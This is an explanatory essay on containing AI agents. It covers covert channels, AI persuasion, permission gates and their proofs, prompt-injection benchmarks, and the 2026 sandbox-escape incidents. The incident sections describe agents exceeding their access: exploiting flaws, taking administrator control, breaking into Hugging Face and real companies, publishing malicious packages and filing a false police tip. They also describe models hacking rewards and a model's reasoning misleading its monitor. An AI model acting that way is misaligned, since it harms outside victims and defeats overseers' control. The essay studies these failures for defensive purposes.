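| 100 | 1.08 million bytes | 3 seconds | 2,500 years |

A limit on the rate therefore protects large secrets very well but small ones hardly at all. Anthropic's *Activating ASL3 protections*, published in May 2025, describes a modern use of the idea, in which the company began to restrict how fast data can leave the computers that hold its model weights, so that a theft would take long enough or look unusual enough for its security systems to stop it. The limits were preliminary, and they apply to ordinary network traffic, which is far faster than anything in the table. A rate limit would do nothing to protect a bank password. It is better to keep a short secret outside the boundary, as the payment service does.

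Language models can also hide messages in their choice of words in ordinary prose, a covert channel that Lampson did not have to consider. *STEGOGUARD-LM* (2026) notes that some methods of doing this are provably secure, which limits what any detector can achieve.

### The human reader

Even if engineers could close every covert channel, somebody would still read the output. The oracle AI of the early boxing proposals, which only answers questions, has this one channel by design. If its box is perfect, it can still affect the world through its answers, by persuading or bribing the people in charge or by giving advice with consequences they don't foresee. *Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI* also lists traps, social engineering and dependence on the oracle among the ways it could harm people.

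For years the worry about AI persuasion rested mostly on thought experiments. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people. In the first, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, chatted in text with an AI or a person who tried to change their mind, and rated it again. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters picked the issues, prepared for about eight hours on average and earned more if they did well. The AI systems moved opinion 4.6 points further than the debaters did. In a separate test, an AI raised more than three times as much real money for a charity as professional fundraisers did.

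The second experiment bears more directly on containment. Debaters who had spent two sessions practicing against the AI and studying its replies still trailed it by 4.1 points. The researchers then limited the AI to the length and speed of human messages. Its average reply fell from 294 words to about 51, its response time rose from almost instant to about a minute and a half, and its lead over the coached debaters disappeared.

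That looks like Lampson's less demanding alternative applied to a human reader. A company could make an agent state its case in 50 words, which would also give an approver less to read. But the limit only brought the AI down to the level of very good human persuaders, who do talk people into things. It is also uncertain how far the result applies to someone guarding an AI. The participants weren't told to resist, and nothing serious depended on their answer. A guard would have been warned, but might deal with the same system for months. Jenkins and colleagues suspect that slight, persistent influence may be more dangerous than an open attack, because it builds up unnoticed.

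A more radical proposal, called STEM AI, is to limit what the system knows about its readers by training it only on abstract science, engineering and mathematics, with no data about people. A system that has never learned how people think should be much worse at deceiving them. One version would allow only data that would be just as likely in a universe with different physics and no people.

This is hard in practice. The choice of problems, and even their wording, reveals something about the technology and minds of whoever set them. Filtering such hints out of language models' training text would be harder still, since people wrote most of it. Many valuable scientific tasks are also not abstract. To design a faster processor, a system needs to know how today's factories work and what the processor's customers want, and it would benefit from discussing the design with engineers in English.

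### Is boxing easier than it looks?

Some people who write about AI safety online think the field gave up on boxing too early. To the common objection that boxing is like playing chess against a far stronger player, they reply that people set up the board and can leave the AI with almost no pieces. People can cut the network connection, give whoever talks to the system no power to release it, rotate staff, keep the answers dry and forbid certain subjects. These writers also argue that even imperfect containment helps because it gives people more time, whereas a system with almost the right goals might still be disastrous.

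One of these writers goes further, arguing that a sandbox could confine an AI of any ability with almost no loss of performance. The developer would remove clocks, network access and sources of randomness, so that the program runs identically every time, and would choose the training data carefully. Rare hardware errors would still let some information in, but it would be random and therefore useless for escaping.

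The main reply is that "no cost in performance" refers only to computing speed. A confined system may calculate as fast as a free one and still be unable to do most of what people want. To get a cure for cancer, they have to tell it about human biology. To win an election, they have to tell it how society works, and a rival who supplies more complete and recent data is likely to do better. Users will therefore loosen the confinement a little at a time, and commercial pressure encourages this. As AI spreads, somebody will also confine a system carelessly or not at all.

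The reply has held up better as a prediction about what people do. Cowork's virtual machine confines Claude to the folders the user shares, but Anthropic notes that this holds only until the user adds connectors. The case for strict boxing is stronger for work whose results a machine can check, such as the agents' proofs about operating systems, because the system does not have to convince a reader that the results are right. Such work is valuable, but it does not include paying suppliers.

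Users also grant a lot of access they don't need. In *Beyond Static Sandboxing*, Sidik and Rokach (2026) studied OpenClaw, a popular open-source agent program that offered every session at least 15 tools by default. An agent that only had to summarize a document could also run commands and start other agents. Across 500 test tasks, agents used on average about 5% of their available tools. A company that knew which tools each task needed could withdraw most of that access and still get the same work done.

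### Narrowing permissions

Sidik and Rokach tried to have software work that out. Their system, AgentWarden, sorts each request into a type, such as summarizing or web research, and gives the agent only the tools for that type. Another component checks each tool call before it runs, and a third learns from the logs, by trial and error, which tools each type of task needs. For summarizing, the system removed 73% of the tools, including all the dangerous ones.

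AgentWarden did very little against prompt injection. On AgentDojo, a benchmark with 949 attack cases, attackers reached their goal 90.3% of the time without AgentWarden and 88.9% with it. AgentWarden controls which tools the agent calls, but not what the agent reads, which is where the attacks arrive. If the task needs a tool that sends messages, an attacker can use that tool too.

The learned part was also fragile. In production tests, both trained versions ended up allowing only one tool, memory search, for every type of task. The training had rewarded economy with tools, in a simulation where an agent's tool use rose and fell with the number available. AgentWarden detects this kind of collapse and reverts to human-written rules. Sidik and Rokach also found that one agent framework could run commands on the local computer without passing through their checker, which violates complete mediation.

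Another approach uses typed permissions. In programming, a type states what kind of value a piece of code may use or produce. A compiler, the program that translates source code for the computer, rejects code that breaks these rules. *LACUNA* (Zhao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) treats each permission as a value in the program. The agent writes its next action as code, which can open a file or use the network only if the surrounding program has given it the matching value. The compiler checks the whole action before any of it runs. If one line breaks a rule, none of the action runs, and the agent gets the error message and tries again.

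The types can also control where data goes. A developer can wrap a confidential contract so that only code with no permissions can process it, and that code's output stays wrapped. An AI model on an outside server can then plan the analysis without seeing the contract. A trusted model on the company's own computer reads the text, but the code it writes cannot send the text anywhere.

Zhao and colleagues also used the AgentDojo attacks, and gave each agent only the permissions its task required. Attackers succeeded in 7 of 949 trials with one model and 1 of 949 with another. The gap between these results and AgentWarden's 88.9% is large, though the two studies used different models. Much of the gap is probably because Zhao and colleagues fitted the permissions to the task, while AgentWarden chose among a few broad types. An earlier design, CaMeL, stopped the attacks about as well, with 0 and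 1 successful attacks on the same two models.

Having to write every action as checked code can lower an agent's success rate. On a set of 392 customer-service tasks without attacks, an agent using LACUNA solved 76%, compared with 90% for the same model calling its tools in the usual way. The gap may narrow as models get better at Scala, the relatively uncommon language LACUNA uses.

The protection also depends on how narrowly a developer sets the agent's permissions, as Zhao and colleagues acknowledge. If the payments agent receives a function that pays only the bank accounts already on file, and no function that changes those accounts, an instruction hidden in an invoice can't make it send money to a new one. A general function for transferring money would make that possible, and the compiler would accept either program.

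## What can be proved about containment

Proofs about system software suggest that a boundary can be made very reliable. A well-publicized proof that seems to rule out containment is mathematically sound, but it concerns a far harder task than sandboxing. In *Superintelligence cannot be contained*, Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2016) argued that the limits of computing itself rule out strict containment of a superintelligence. A journal published the paper in 2021, and the Max Planck Society presented it to the public in *We wouldn’t be able to control superintelligent machines*.

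### From halting to harm

The argument starts from Alan Turing's 1936 proof that no program can solve the halting problem, which is to tell whether any given program will finish or run forever on a given input. Suppose a checker could always get this right. A programmer could then write a program that runs the checker on its own code and does the opposite, stopping if the checker predicts that it will run forever and looping forever if the checker predicts that it will stop. Either prediction would be wrong, so no such checker can exist. Computer scientists call a problem like this undecidable.

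Alfonseca and colleagues define two functions. Harm(R, D) takes a program R and its input D, and returns "true" if running R on D would harm people. For a superintelligence, D would be the state of the world. Control(R, D) blocks the program if Harm returns "true" and otherwise lets it run. The "containment problem" is to provide both functions for every program.

The proof uses a program called HaltHarm. It takes any program T and input I and runs T on I in isolation, where T can't affect anybody. If T finishes, HaltHarm then carries out some definite harmful act. So

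Harm(HaltHarm, (T, I)) = true if and only if T halts on I.

Anyone with a working Harm function could use it to solve the halting problem. Turing showed that this is impossible, so there is no general Harm function, and no Control function that relies on one. To apply this result to a superintelligence, Alfonseca and colleagues assume that such a system can run any program and that at least one of its possible actions harms people. They think this is unavoidable in a machine meant to help with problems like epidemics and climate change.

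The result depends on what the checker is required to do. It must handle every possible program, including programs with unlimited time and memory, and always finish with the right answer, without missing a harmful program or stopping a harmless one. A sealed box with no channels stops all harm, but it fails this definition of containment because it also stops everything else.

### The reply from Cambridge

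In February 2021, the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) at the University of Cambridge published *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'*. Its main objection is that engineers study particular programs, not arbitrary ones. Similarly, Pythagoras' theorem has a proof even though no procedure can prove or refute every mathematical statement. *On Controllability of AI* (2020), which is much more pessimistic about containing powerful AI, also notes that the proof in *Superintelligence cannot be contained* covers only arbitrary programs.

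This objection is right, and an example from the original paper supports it. A busy beaver is a simple abstract machine that writes the most symbols possible for a machine of its size before stopping. No general method can identify busy beavers of every size. The 2021 paper described the five-state case as open, with about 40 machines that nobody had proved would run forever. An online collaboration settled that case in 2024 with a computer-checked proof, but the general problem remains undecidable.

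CSER also writes that it takes deliberate effort to write a program whose outcome is unpredictable in principle. The same 40 machines make this claim less comforting. Nobody designed them to be difficult; they turned up in a search through small machines. Their outcomes were all predictable in principle, but some took about two decades to work out and were still unknown in 2010.

CSER also argues that engineers could design even a very capable AI not to run arbitrary programs. That looks less promising now that companies sell agents that mainly write and run new programs. Language models also have billions of parameters set by training, which nobody designed to be easy to analyse. The theorem doesn't rule out proving that one particular model will never harm anyone, but nobody has the formal definition of "harm" that such a proof would need, and no known method could prove this for a large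 model. CSER accepts that AI may be unpredictable in practice and calls this a great potential source of risk.

### Asking less of the checker

Real computers have finite memory, so in principle somebody could check a fixed neural network by trying every input. Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2024) point out in *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* that this makes the problem decidable, but that the check would take far too long. An input of 1,000 bits, or about 20 words of text, has 2¹⁰⁰⁰ possible values, roughly a 1 followed by 301 zeros.

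It helps much more to let the checker make mistakes. The 2021 version of Alfonseca's paper, unlike the 2016 version, concedes that approximate solutions are possible, at best with a small but positive error rate. A designer can also choose which errors to accept. In *Computability Classes for Enforcement Mechanisms*, Hamlen, Morrisett and Schneider (2006) describe a checker that must admit only programs that eventually stop. It simulates each program for up to 100 steps, admits those that stop by then, and rejects the rest. It never admits a program that runs forever, but it also rejects programs that would stop after 101 steps. LACUNA's compiler similarly rejects any action that it can't show to be within the agent's permissions.

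Another option is to monitor a program as it runs instead of predicting what it will do. For example, a monitor can stop a program just before it overwrites the part of a disk that starts the computer, even though no general method can tell in advance whether an arbitrary program will ever do this. Hamlen and colleagues show that monitors can enforce some rules that no advance check can, because a monitor only has to recognize the forbidden event when it is about to happen.

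Melo and colleagues apply a similar idea to AI. A "judge" function examines each output, and if it rejects one, the system returns a harmless default instead. As long as the model finishes, the combined system always satisfies the judge, whatever the model outputs. The difficulty is writing a judge that captures what people want.

### A payment gate with a proof

The payments agent from earlier gives a case small enough to prove by hand. Suppose the payment service keeps a list of supplier accounts and a running total, s, of what it has paid today. The agent can't change either. It can only send requests, each consisting of an account a and an amount x. The service pays if all of these hold:

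- a is on the list
- 0 < x ≤ $5,000
- s + x ≤ $50,000

It then adds x to s. Otherwise it refuses and leaves s alone.

The claim is that on any day, whatever requests arrive, every payment goes to a listed account and is at most $5,000, and the payments total at most $50,000. At the start of the day s is zero and the service has paid nothing, so the claim holds. Suppose it holds after some number of requests, and another arrives. If the service refuses, nothing changes. If it pays, the request has passed all three tests, so the account is on the list, the amount is at most $5,000 and the new total is at most $50,000. The claim still holds in both cases, so by induction it holds after any number of requests.

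The proof doesn't depend on the sender's intelligence. A superintelligence might be far better than a clerk at choosing which request to send, but each request still consists of an account and an amount, and the proof covers every possible sequence of these requests. The service doesn't need to infer the agent's goals or predict its next action.

Writing the proof also exposes mistakes. Without the test that x is greater than zero, a "payment" of minus $40,000 would lower the running total and allow more spending, and the induction would fail at that step. The argument assumes that the service handles one request at a time. If it checked two requests against the same total before adding either, both could pass even if together they exceeded the limit. *Agenra* (Shivakumar, Priya and Gao, 2026) makes the same assumption in much more elaborate proofs about what agents may do.

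A newer impossibility argument concerns AI that modifies itself. Gumbau Mezquita (2026), in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, accepts that a checker can in principle verify one fixed, finite system, but argues that no general algorithm can tell from a system's current safety certificate whether it will still be safe after it next modifies itself. Supervision by another AI doesn't solve this, because a supervisor able to audit a general AI would also be a general AI and need auditing.

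This is a serious problem for anyone who wants to certify the agent. The payment gate avoids it because its proof contains no claim about the agent. The agent could rewrite itself between requests without affecting the guarantee, as long as the gate stays the same. Gumbau Mezquita objects that this kind of monitor prevents the agent from taking any action that the monitor's restricted language can't express, but the gate is meant to restrict a payments agent in this way.

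### Gates in use

Companies can already buy gates of roughly this kind. AWS's *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is now generally available* (2026) announced a service that intercepts an agent's requests to its tools and checks each one against rules kept outside the agent's code. It blocks all requests by default. AWS notes that for this to work at scale, the rules have to be easier to reason about than the agent's behavior.

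Even short rules can be wrong. AWS's *Understanding Cedar policies* gives an example in which one named employee may issue refunds of "$500 or less". The rule below it allows only amounts under 500, so the gate would refuse a refund of exactly $500. This error is a safe one, but a proof would not reveal it, just as a proof would not reveal the mistake in Anthropic's proxy rule.

In *LEANGUARD*, Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues (2026) tested a gate whose decision procedure they had proved correct in Lean, a language for programs and computer-checked proofs. They wrote 45 rules for simulated retail, airline and telecom customer service and ran five language models with and without the gate. The models carried out at least 33 forbidden actions without the gate and none with it. When the gate also explained its refusals, the models completed 70.9% of tasks, compared with 72.7% without the gate,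 a difference that could be due to chance.

A second benchmark tested deliberate attacks. The gate cut the success rate of direct prompt injection from 57.9% to 5.9%. Success on legitimate tasks also fell, from 53.1% to 12.5%, because the researchers had given the agents permission only to read. Little was lost where that rule fitted the work. On telecom tasks, which rarely require changing anything, the agents did just as well with the gate as without it, while the success rate of attacks fell from 55.1% to 2.4%.

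Rules are easiest to write when each request has a fixed meaning. *Tether* (2026) points out that terminal commands have no fixed meaning, and that running one to see what it does may cause the damage the rules are meant to prevent. Its solution is to run the command on a temporary layer over the real files, hold its network requests at a proxy, and use its system calls to infer what it is doing.

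Proofs can also help with shutting an agent down. In *TrustBound*, Nandi, Bose and colleagues (2026) consider a company that pauses an agent after it requests a $200 hotel payment. The pause doesn't cancel the request, so the payment may still go through minutes later. They proved in Lean that no further payment can occur once the service has stopped accepting new requests and every earlier request has either completed or irreversibly lost its authority. Knowing which payments happened also requires truthful reports from the payment provider.

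### Outside the proof

A proof about a gate covers only the program as its designer modelled it. For example, if the toy service forgot s in a power cut, a restart at noon would allow another $50,000 that day. Nandi and colleagues leave protection against power loss to whoever deploys their service. Shivakumar and colleagues still have to trust the compiler and the code that translates requests for the proved part. Hickey's project carried proofs down to the processor's design, but a manufactured chip may be faulty even if its design is right.

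The company can also configure a correct gate badly. Nandi and colleagues stress that a second credential able to make payments breaks their guarantee, and that the service's own records can't show what bypassed it. Changing the rules can also have odd effects, even when the gate enforces both the old and new rules perfectly. In an example from Shivakumar and colleagues, an agent may delete B once and A once, under two separate permissions. Somebody then widens the first permission to cover either object. If the agent deletes A, the system counts that deletion against the widened permission, so the agent can delete A a second time but can no longer delete B.

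The proof also omits covert channels. Amounts up to $5,000, counted in cents, have 500,000 possible values, so each payment can carry almost 19 bits to the supplier who receives it, and 14 payments could transmit a 256-bit key. The limits don't prevent this. *Enforceable Security Policies* (Schneider, 2000) explains why a monitor can't precisely enforce a ban on leaks. Whether an amount reveals a secret depends on what the agent would have paid if the secret had been different, and a monitor sees only what the agent actually did. The paper also shows that monitors can only stop bad events, so no gate can guarantee that suppliers get paid.

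Ordinary text can also be a channel for harm. The gate from Sankar and colleagues checks actions but not replies. In customer service and travel, attacks whose harm lay in the reply itself succeeded 30.2% of the time with the gate and 41.0% without it.

The proof's largest omission is harm that the rules allow. An agent that sends $50,000 a day to a dishonest supplier on the list would empty the $5 million account in 100 working days, and the proof would still be true. The company could require each payment to match a purchase order and a delivery record. That would stop some fraud, but the guarantee would then depend on those records, and somebody can forge a delivery record.

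An ideal gate would pass every harmless request and stop every harmful one. If the requests can be arbitrary programs, Alfonseca's theorem rules this out, so a real gate must refuse some harmless programs, let some harmful ones through, or leave some undecided. The theorem still allows a gate that enforces a simpler rule without exception. With payments, the obstacle to an ideal gate is more practical. To determine whether the company owes a supplier $3,000, someone has to find out whether the goods arrived.

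## Containment failures of 2026

In 2026, several of the sandboxes in which AI companies test their models failed. Unlike a payment gate, which accepts only one kind of request, these sandboxes typically have to offer a command line, programming tools and some way to download software. Most of the known failures happened during cybersecurity evaluations, in which a developer measures how well an agent can hack by asking it to break into a practice target.

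Containment failed in three ways. Sometimes people had misconfigured the boundary and left open a channel they thought was closed. Sometimes an agent found a flaw nobody had known about. In other cases the boundary worked as designed, but the agent misused access it had been given deliberately. The largest incident involved more than one of these.

### OpenAI and Hugging Face

According to the technical report OpenAI published in August, an agent in training received a spreadsheet task on May 8 that depended on files stored online. Its container had no internet access, which unintentionally made the task impossible. After working on it for a long time, the agent tried to reach the internet through an internal service that supplies software packages, one of the few things it could contact. The attempt failed but left a file on the service.

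Four days later, an agent in another training run was also missing a file. It left a note on the package service asking any other agent to upload it. Other agents found notes like this and added their own, until the service became a message board. They didn't have to break anything, because OpenAI had given them all the same login. In Lampson's terms, the board was a storage channel between agents that were supposed to be working separately.

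By May 26, agents had used a flaw in the service to reach the internet, partly by using information from the board. Around the same time, an internal team at OpenAI noticed the board and some of the forbidden internet access. The activity continued into June, and on June 26 agents taking a cybersecurity test called ExploitGym gained administrator rights over the service.

A monitoring tool raised an alert the next day. Staff traced the suspicious traffic to ExploitGym and saw that agents were using the package service to exchange messages and move through the network. The on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the test. Heavy activity by the agents brought the service down late on July 4, and staff discovered that agents had administrator control only when they investigated the outage. They took the service offline, revoked the agents' credentials, blocked the flaw and reported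 it to the software's maker. OpenAI says the leaders responsible for incident response still did not see how significant the message board was. Cybersecurity tests resumed on July 7.

Agents were back on the internet early on July 8. They also rebuilt their message board in a form that got around the recent restrictions. The next day, one agent took control of the virtual machine containing its sandbox and tried to connect to the internet directly. OpenAI's network controls blocked the connection, so the agent went through the package service, using another previously unknown flaw.

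Agents in several separate tests then worked out that Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, might hold the answers to their tasks. They found login credentials that Hugging Face users had accidentally exposed online, and between July 11 and July 13 they used them along with weaknesses in Hugging Face's own systems. The agents ran code on 41 production servers and downloaded four private code repositories. They went from one server process to administrator access across several groups of machines in less than 13 hours.

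Hugging Face announced the attack on July 16. *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* (Booth, 2026) reports that Hugging Face had already gone to the police without knowing whose agents were responsible. On July 17, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data. A new alert on July 19 led OpenAI's staff to investigate activity on their own network, and on July 20 they found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had saved. They stopped the test and told Hugging Face, 12 days after the agents had regained internet access and 23 days after the June 27 alert.

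The July 19 alert came from another break-in, at OpenAI itself. Agents used a recently published Linux kernel flaw to escape a container and take over its host machine, then reached part of the company's cloud systems. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* reports that they could read 956 stored secrets, including the monitoring tool's credentials. An agent that can log in to the monitoring tool may be able to defeat containment and monitoring together, which would be a common-cause failure.

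### Why the agents went looking

OpenAI traces much of this behavior to tasks that the agents could not complete in the intended way. In the ExploitGym test, an agent must find and exploit a weakness in a piece of software. The test's creators had warned that some tasks might be impossible, and OpenAI found that no model had ever solved 198 of the 898. Those 198 tasks, 22% of the test, made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. A never-solved task was about 47 times as likely to come up there as a solved one.

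That ratio doesn't show that impossibility alone was responsible. Agents tend to spend longer on hard tasks, and OpenAI also found that agents allowed more reasoning were more likely to join the board. The research model behind most of the intrusion had been trained to be persistent and rarely gave up.

Training had also rewarded this sort of behavior. In one exercise, an agent had to recreate a software library without seeing the original. It found a way to reach the original, copied it and received a reward. When OpenAI reviewed one of the training runs that produced the research model, it found that agents probed systems outside their task more often as training went on.

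OpenAI had also removed some of its customer safeguards to measure the most that the models could do. It later built an evaluation of how often a model compromises systems outside its task during ExploitGym. In preliminary tests with the standing instructions and surrounding software of Codex, OpenAI's coding product, that rate fell to less than 1% of the baseline.

This effect is large but relative to the baseline, so it does not show how likely a similar incident is among Codex users. OpenAI also built the test after it knew what to look for. The result still suggests that a model behaves very differently when somebody tells it to stay within bounds.

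### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI divides its remedies into security, monitoring, alignment and incident response. Most of the security changes are containment measures. High-risk code written by models must now run in virtual machines, with one set of network controls at the sandbox and an independent set around the whole group of computers. Technical controls should stop an agent, or a service it has taken over, from changing those limits. OpenAI removed the package service from the test environment and is restricting or replacing other services that agents can still reach. It is also developing tools that use its own models to regularly attack the environment.

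OpenAI has extended automated review of models' written reasoning to training and testing. Its earlier monitoring focused on models its staff used for coding. OpenAI says its current system would have alerted the security team more than a day before agents broke into Hugging Face. Severe alerts now reach staff at any hour, and OpenAI expects them to pause the work if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that an alert is a false alarm.

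The 30-minute rule reverses what happened on June 27, when the test continued because nobody saw enough reason to stop it. The rule requires a different default for the people in charge, not a stronger sandbox, so it changes how people and AI divide work. It depends on somebody responding, and OpenAI is working on a way to stop a test automatically if nobody does.

The alignment changes include training models to avoid unauthorized access and harm to outsiders, and setting thresholds at which staff must intervene in a training run. The new response plan specifies in advance which teams take part and who may pause a run or isolate a system. On July 25, OpenAI also stopped all training and use of the research model and the models derived from it.

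### Anthropic's four incidents

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search its own records. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), staff began reviewing 141,006 test runs on July 23 and stopped all cybersecurity evaluations that day. By July 24 they had found three incidents, the earliest from April.

In each test, Claude had to find a hidden piece of data on a fictional company's network. Its instructions said it was in a simulation with no internet access. An outside partner, Irregular, had built the test environment, and a misunderstanding between the two companies left it connected to the real internet, so Claude could reach outside systems without bypassing any barrier.

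Claude Opus 4.7 could not reach its fictional target in four of the runs. It found a real company with the same name and broke into that instead, gaining access to several hundred rows of its data. Each time, it recognized that the company was real and carried on. In two of the runs, it reasoned that the company must be part of the exercise.

Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package in a public registry, and 15 real systems downloaded and ran it. One belonged to a security company, and Claude used credentials taken from that system to enter more of the company's systems. The registry's defenses removed the package after about an hour.

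The third model, which Anthropic used only for research, scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application. It stopped when it concluded that the company was real. When researchers restarted it from earlier points in the run, it usually kept attacking, so the stop may have been luck.

A fourth incident came to light in August, among records the first search had missed. In January, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 had been unable to abort its task and had broken into outside systems. Anthropic then widened the search to 481 million records and found nothing else as serious.

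The four incidents involved seven runs, each with 10 to 34 hours of active work. Nobody at Anthropic or Irregular noticed at the time, and the first two victims Anthropic reached had not noticed either.

In July, Anthropic judged these cases to be closer to operational failures than alignment failures. By September it had changed its view, mainly because of experiments with the Mythos 5 run. Researchers restarted the model partway through the run and edited the evidence it saw. Clearer signs that the internet was real made the model mention possible harm more often, but didn't meaningfully change its actions until the evidence was unambiguous, when it stopped. Separate copies of Mythos 5, shown the same evidence without the earlier part of the run, were much more likely to conclude that the internet was real. Anthropic concluded that the model's reasoning was biased toward whatever let it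 continue, and that it pursued the task recklessly.

In a simulated version of the exercise, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time. Two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1, did so about 30% of the time. They acted only after stating that the environment was a simulation, which in this case was true, so it is hard to tell how they would behave on the real internet.

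The same biased reasoning can also mislead a monitor. Anthropic tested an automated monitor that reads a model's reasoning after a run to look for sabotage and recklessness. It would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because it also concluded from the reasoning that everything was simulated. This is a common-cause failure in which the layers share an argument rather than software. A monitor that blocks actions as they happen reliably caught the behavior.

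Anthropic acknowledges in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had largely relied on a single layer of protection, the configuration of the test environment. It now runs a classifier (a model that sorts actions into allowed and suspicious) that can block an attempt to leave the sandbox, end the task and alert a person. Outside testers must by default cut off the internet and verify this before every evaluation. They should also check that each task has a solution and write limits as instructions. For example, they should tell the model not to use the internet instead of saying that it has no access, because the instruction still applies if the model discovers that it does have access.

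### Access that people had granted

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, deliberately gave models internet access in its cybersecurity tests, as it normally did at the time. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 went beyond the intended limits in 9 of 43 runs and affected real people and organizations. In this case no boundary failed, because none had been set up to keep the model off the internet. AISI published its account on August 4 and no longer gives models internet access by default in these tests.

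In October, Anthropic disclosed a group of less serious cases, most of which came from the review that began in July. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes four kinds:

- using a basic software flaw to run commands on somebody else's server
- submitting a sensitive form on a real website
- getting around a restriction to reach data that required a token or a fee
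- using link-shortening services to get around limits in Claude's tool for fetching web pages

These incidents mainly involved misuse of permitted access, although the first also involved a flaw in a third party's system. Some of the websites belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic says the effects were minimal. *Anthropic cuts web access in all internal tests after 4 Claude workarounds* (Rijo, 2026) notes that the company did not publish the number of incidents or the share of runs in which they occurred, so outsiders cannot calculate a rate.

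On July 18, Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model, sent the Philadelphia police an invented tip about an unsolved homicide, according to Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). Anthropic had given the model seemingly harmless access to webpages and told it to invent example tasks for randomly chosen ones and carry them out. Anthropic could have prevented the false tip by letting the model read pages but not submit anything, or by having a person approve each submission.

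CBS News' *Philadelphia police say website received "false homicide tip" from Anthropic AI* reports that Anthropic told the police about the tip on October 7. The company has since switched off live internet access in all its internal evaluations until it can confirm that its new monitoring works reliably. Rijo reports that the new tools blocked every case Anthropic described.

According to Axios, Meta has said its models hacked real systems during pre-release testing. The Indian Express reported in *Gemini hacked three companies in first known breakout by Google's AI* (2026) that Google's models had entered the systems of three companies.

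### How long people took to notice

The delays varied from a day to more than half a year.

| Case | How the agent got through | Began | People stopped or discovered it | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's package service | Permitted access, then software flaws | May 26 (first internet access) | July 5 | 40 days |
| OpenAI and Hugging Face | Unknown flaw | July 8 | July 20 | 12 days |
| OpenAI's cloud systems | Published flaw, still unpatched | July 19 | July 20 | About 1 day |
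| Anthropic's first three incidents | Misconfiguration | April (the earliest) | July 24 | About 3 months for the earliest |
| Anthropic's fourth incident | Misconfiguration | January | August | About 7 months |
| False police tip | Permitted access | July 18 | October 7 (Anthropic told the police) | 81 days |

The long delays at Anthropic are the time people took to discover runs that had already ended, while at OpenAI the agents were still active when staff stepped in. The agents at Hugging Face needed less than 13 hours to spread from one process to several groups of machines, so even the shortest delay gives a fast agent plenty of time. An alarm that people act on the next day can limit later damage but could not have prevented that spread.

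The misconfigurations took longest to find, probably because an agent using a connection that was left open produces ordinary traffic, without the signs of a sandbox attack that may set off an alarm. Anthropic says that checking every internet route before the tests, or watching the logs as they ran, would have revealed the problem sooner.

### Ordinary mistakes or outmatched boundaries

Many security specialists attribute these incidents to familiar mistakes. Ross McKerchar of the security company Sophos argues in *When AI doesn't know the target is real* that the security fundamentals of the past three decades still decide the outcome. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* stresses that Anthropic's incidents did not begin with a model deciding to break out. Heidy Khlaaf, a safety engineer at the AI Now Institute who has audited nuclear systems, told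 Booth that sandboxes are "notoriously insecure". In her view, OpenAI's test environment was never truly sealed, because the agents could connect to a service for downloading packages. Nuclear plants, by contrast, often keep critical systems physically disconnected from the internet.

Much of the evidence points to errors that can be explained and fixed without a new theory of AI. Anthropic's models got onto the internet through an open connection and used basic methods, such as guessing weak passwords. Anthropic believes its four incidents would not have occurred if the environments had been isolated as intended. OpenAI gave many agents the same login, left a published kernel flaw unpatched and let a test continue after an alert.

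Others see a warning about stronger models. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the testing company Apollo Research, asked in Booth's article what to expect from much more powerful models if people cannot contain this one. An anonymous OpenAI employee told Booth that models had broken out of sandboxes before and that nobody could block everything a creative AI might try. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network also wants stronger containment, but thinks people should prepare for the possibility that even the best practices will not be enough.

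The events of early July are the best evidence for this view. OpenAI had found one flaw, rebuilt the service and tightened its rules, but within about a day of the restart, agents got out again through flaws that the software's maker did not know about. Fixing each flaw after an agent finds it is ordinary good practice, but it cannot keep up with agents that find the next one so quickly. *SandboxEscapeBench*, a 2026 benchmark, also found that language models could identify and exploit weaknesses that researchers had planted in container sandboxes.

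The two readings are largely compatible, because the mistakes let the agents out and the agents' ability made those mistakes matter. Companies have always made errors like these, but fewer of them are harmless now that models are more capable. A weaker model on Irregular's misconfigured network, for example, might have failed its exercise without noticing the internet connection.

The readings lead to different predictions. If ordinary errors were the main problem, well-configured sandboxes should keep holding as models improve. Anthropic has some evidence that they do. When it searched recent internal evaluations of unreleased models, it found no case of a model breaking through its own sandbox software to reach something outside. It did find misconfigurations that models had used, though none led to damage beyond the sandbox. This evidence is encouraging, but it covers one company over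 a short period, and Anthropic's first search for incidents had missed one.

Training may also make models less likely to leave a sandbox. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that, in a deliberately weakened sandbox, Claude Mythos 5.2 used credentials or files from outside it in 3.1% of scenarios, compared with 39% for Mythos 5. The test measured whether the models would use an available way out, not whether they could break out of a secure sandbox. Mythos 5.2's output also included suspicions that it was being tested more frequently than the output of other recent Claude models did, so its behavior in real use may differ.

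Incident reports are a biased sample because boundaries that hold usually go unreported. OpenAI's network controls blocked a direct connection on July 9, and the software registry removed Claude's malicious package on its own, but both successes became public only because something else had failed. Anthropic's first three incidents involved 6 of the 141,006 runs it reviewed, or about one in 23,500. This isn't a failure rate for sandboxes, because it is unclear how many of the other runs had an open connection. In AISI's tests, every run had an open connection, and the model misused it in about a fifth of them.

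Some failures also stay hidden. Booth reports that new laws in California and New York require companies to disclose an incident only if it risks more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage. OpenAI had no legal duty to announce the attack on Hugging Face, and a less open company could have kept it secret.

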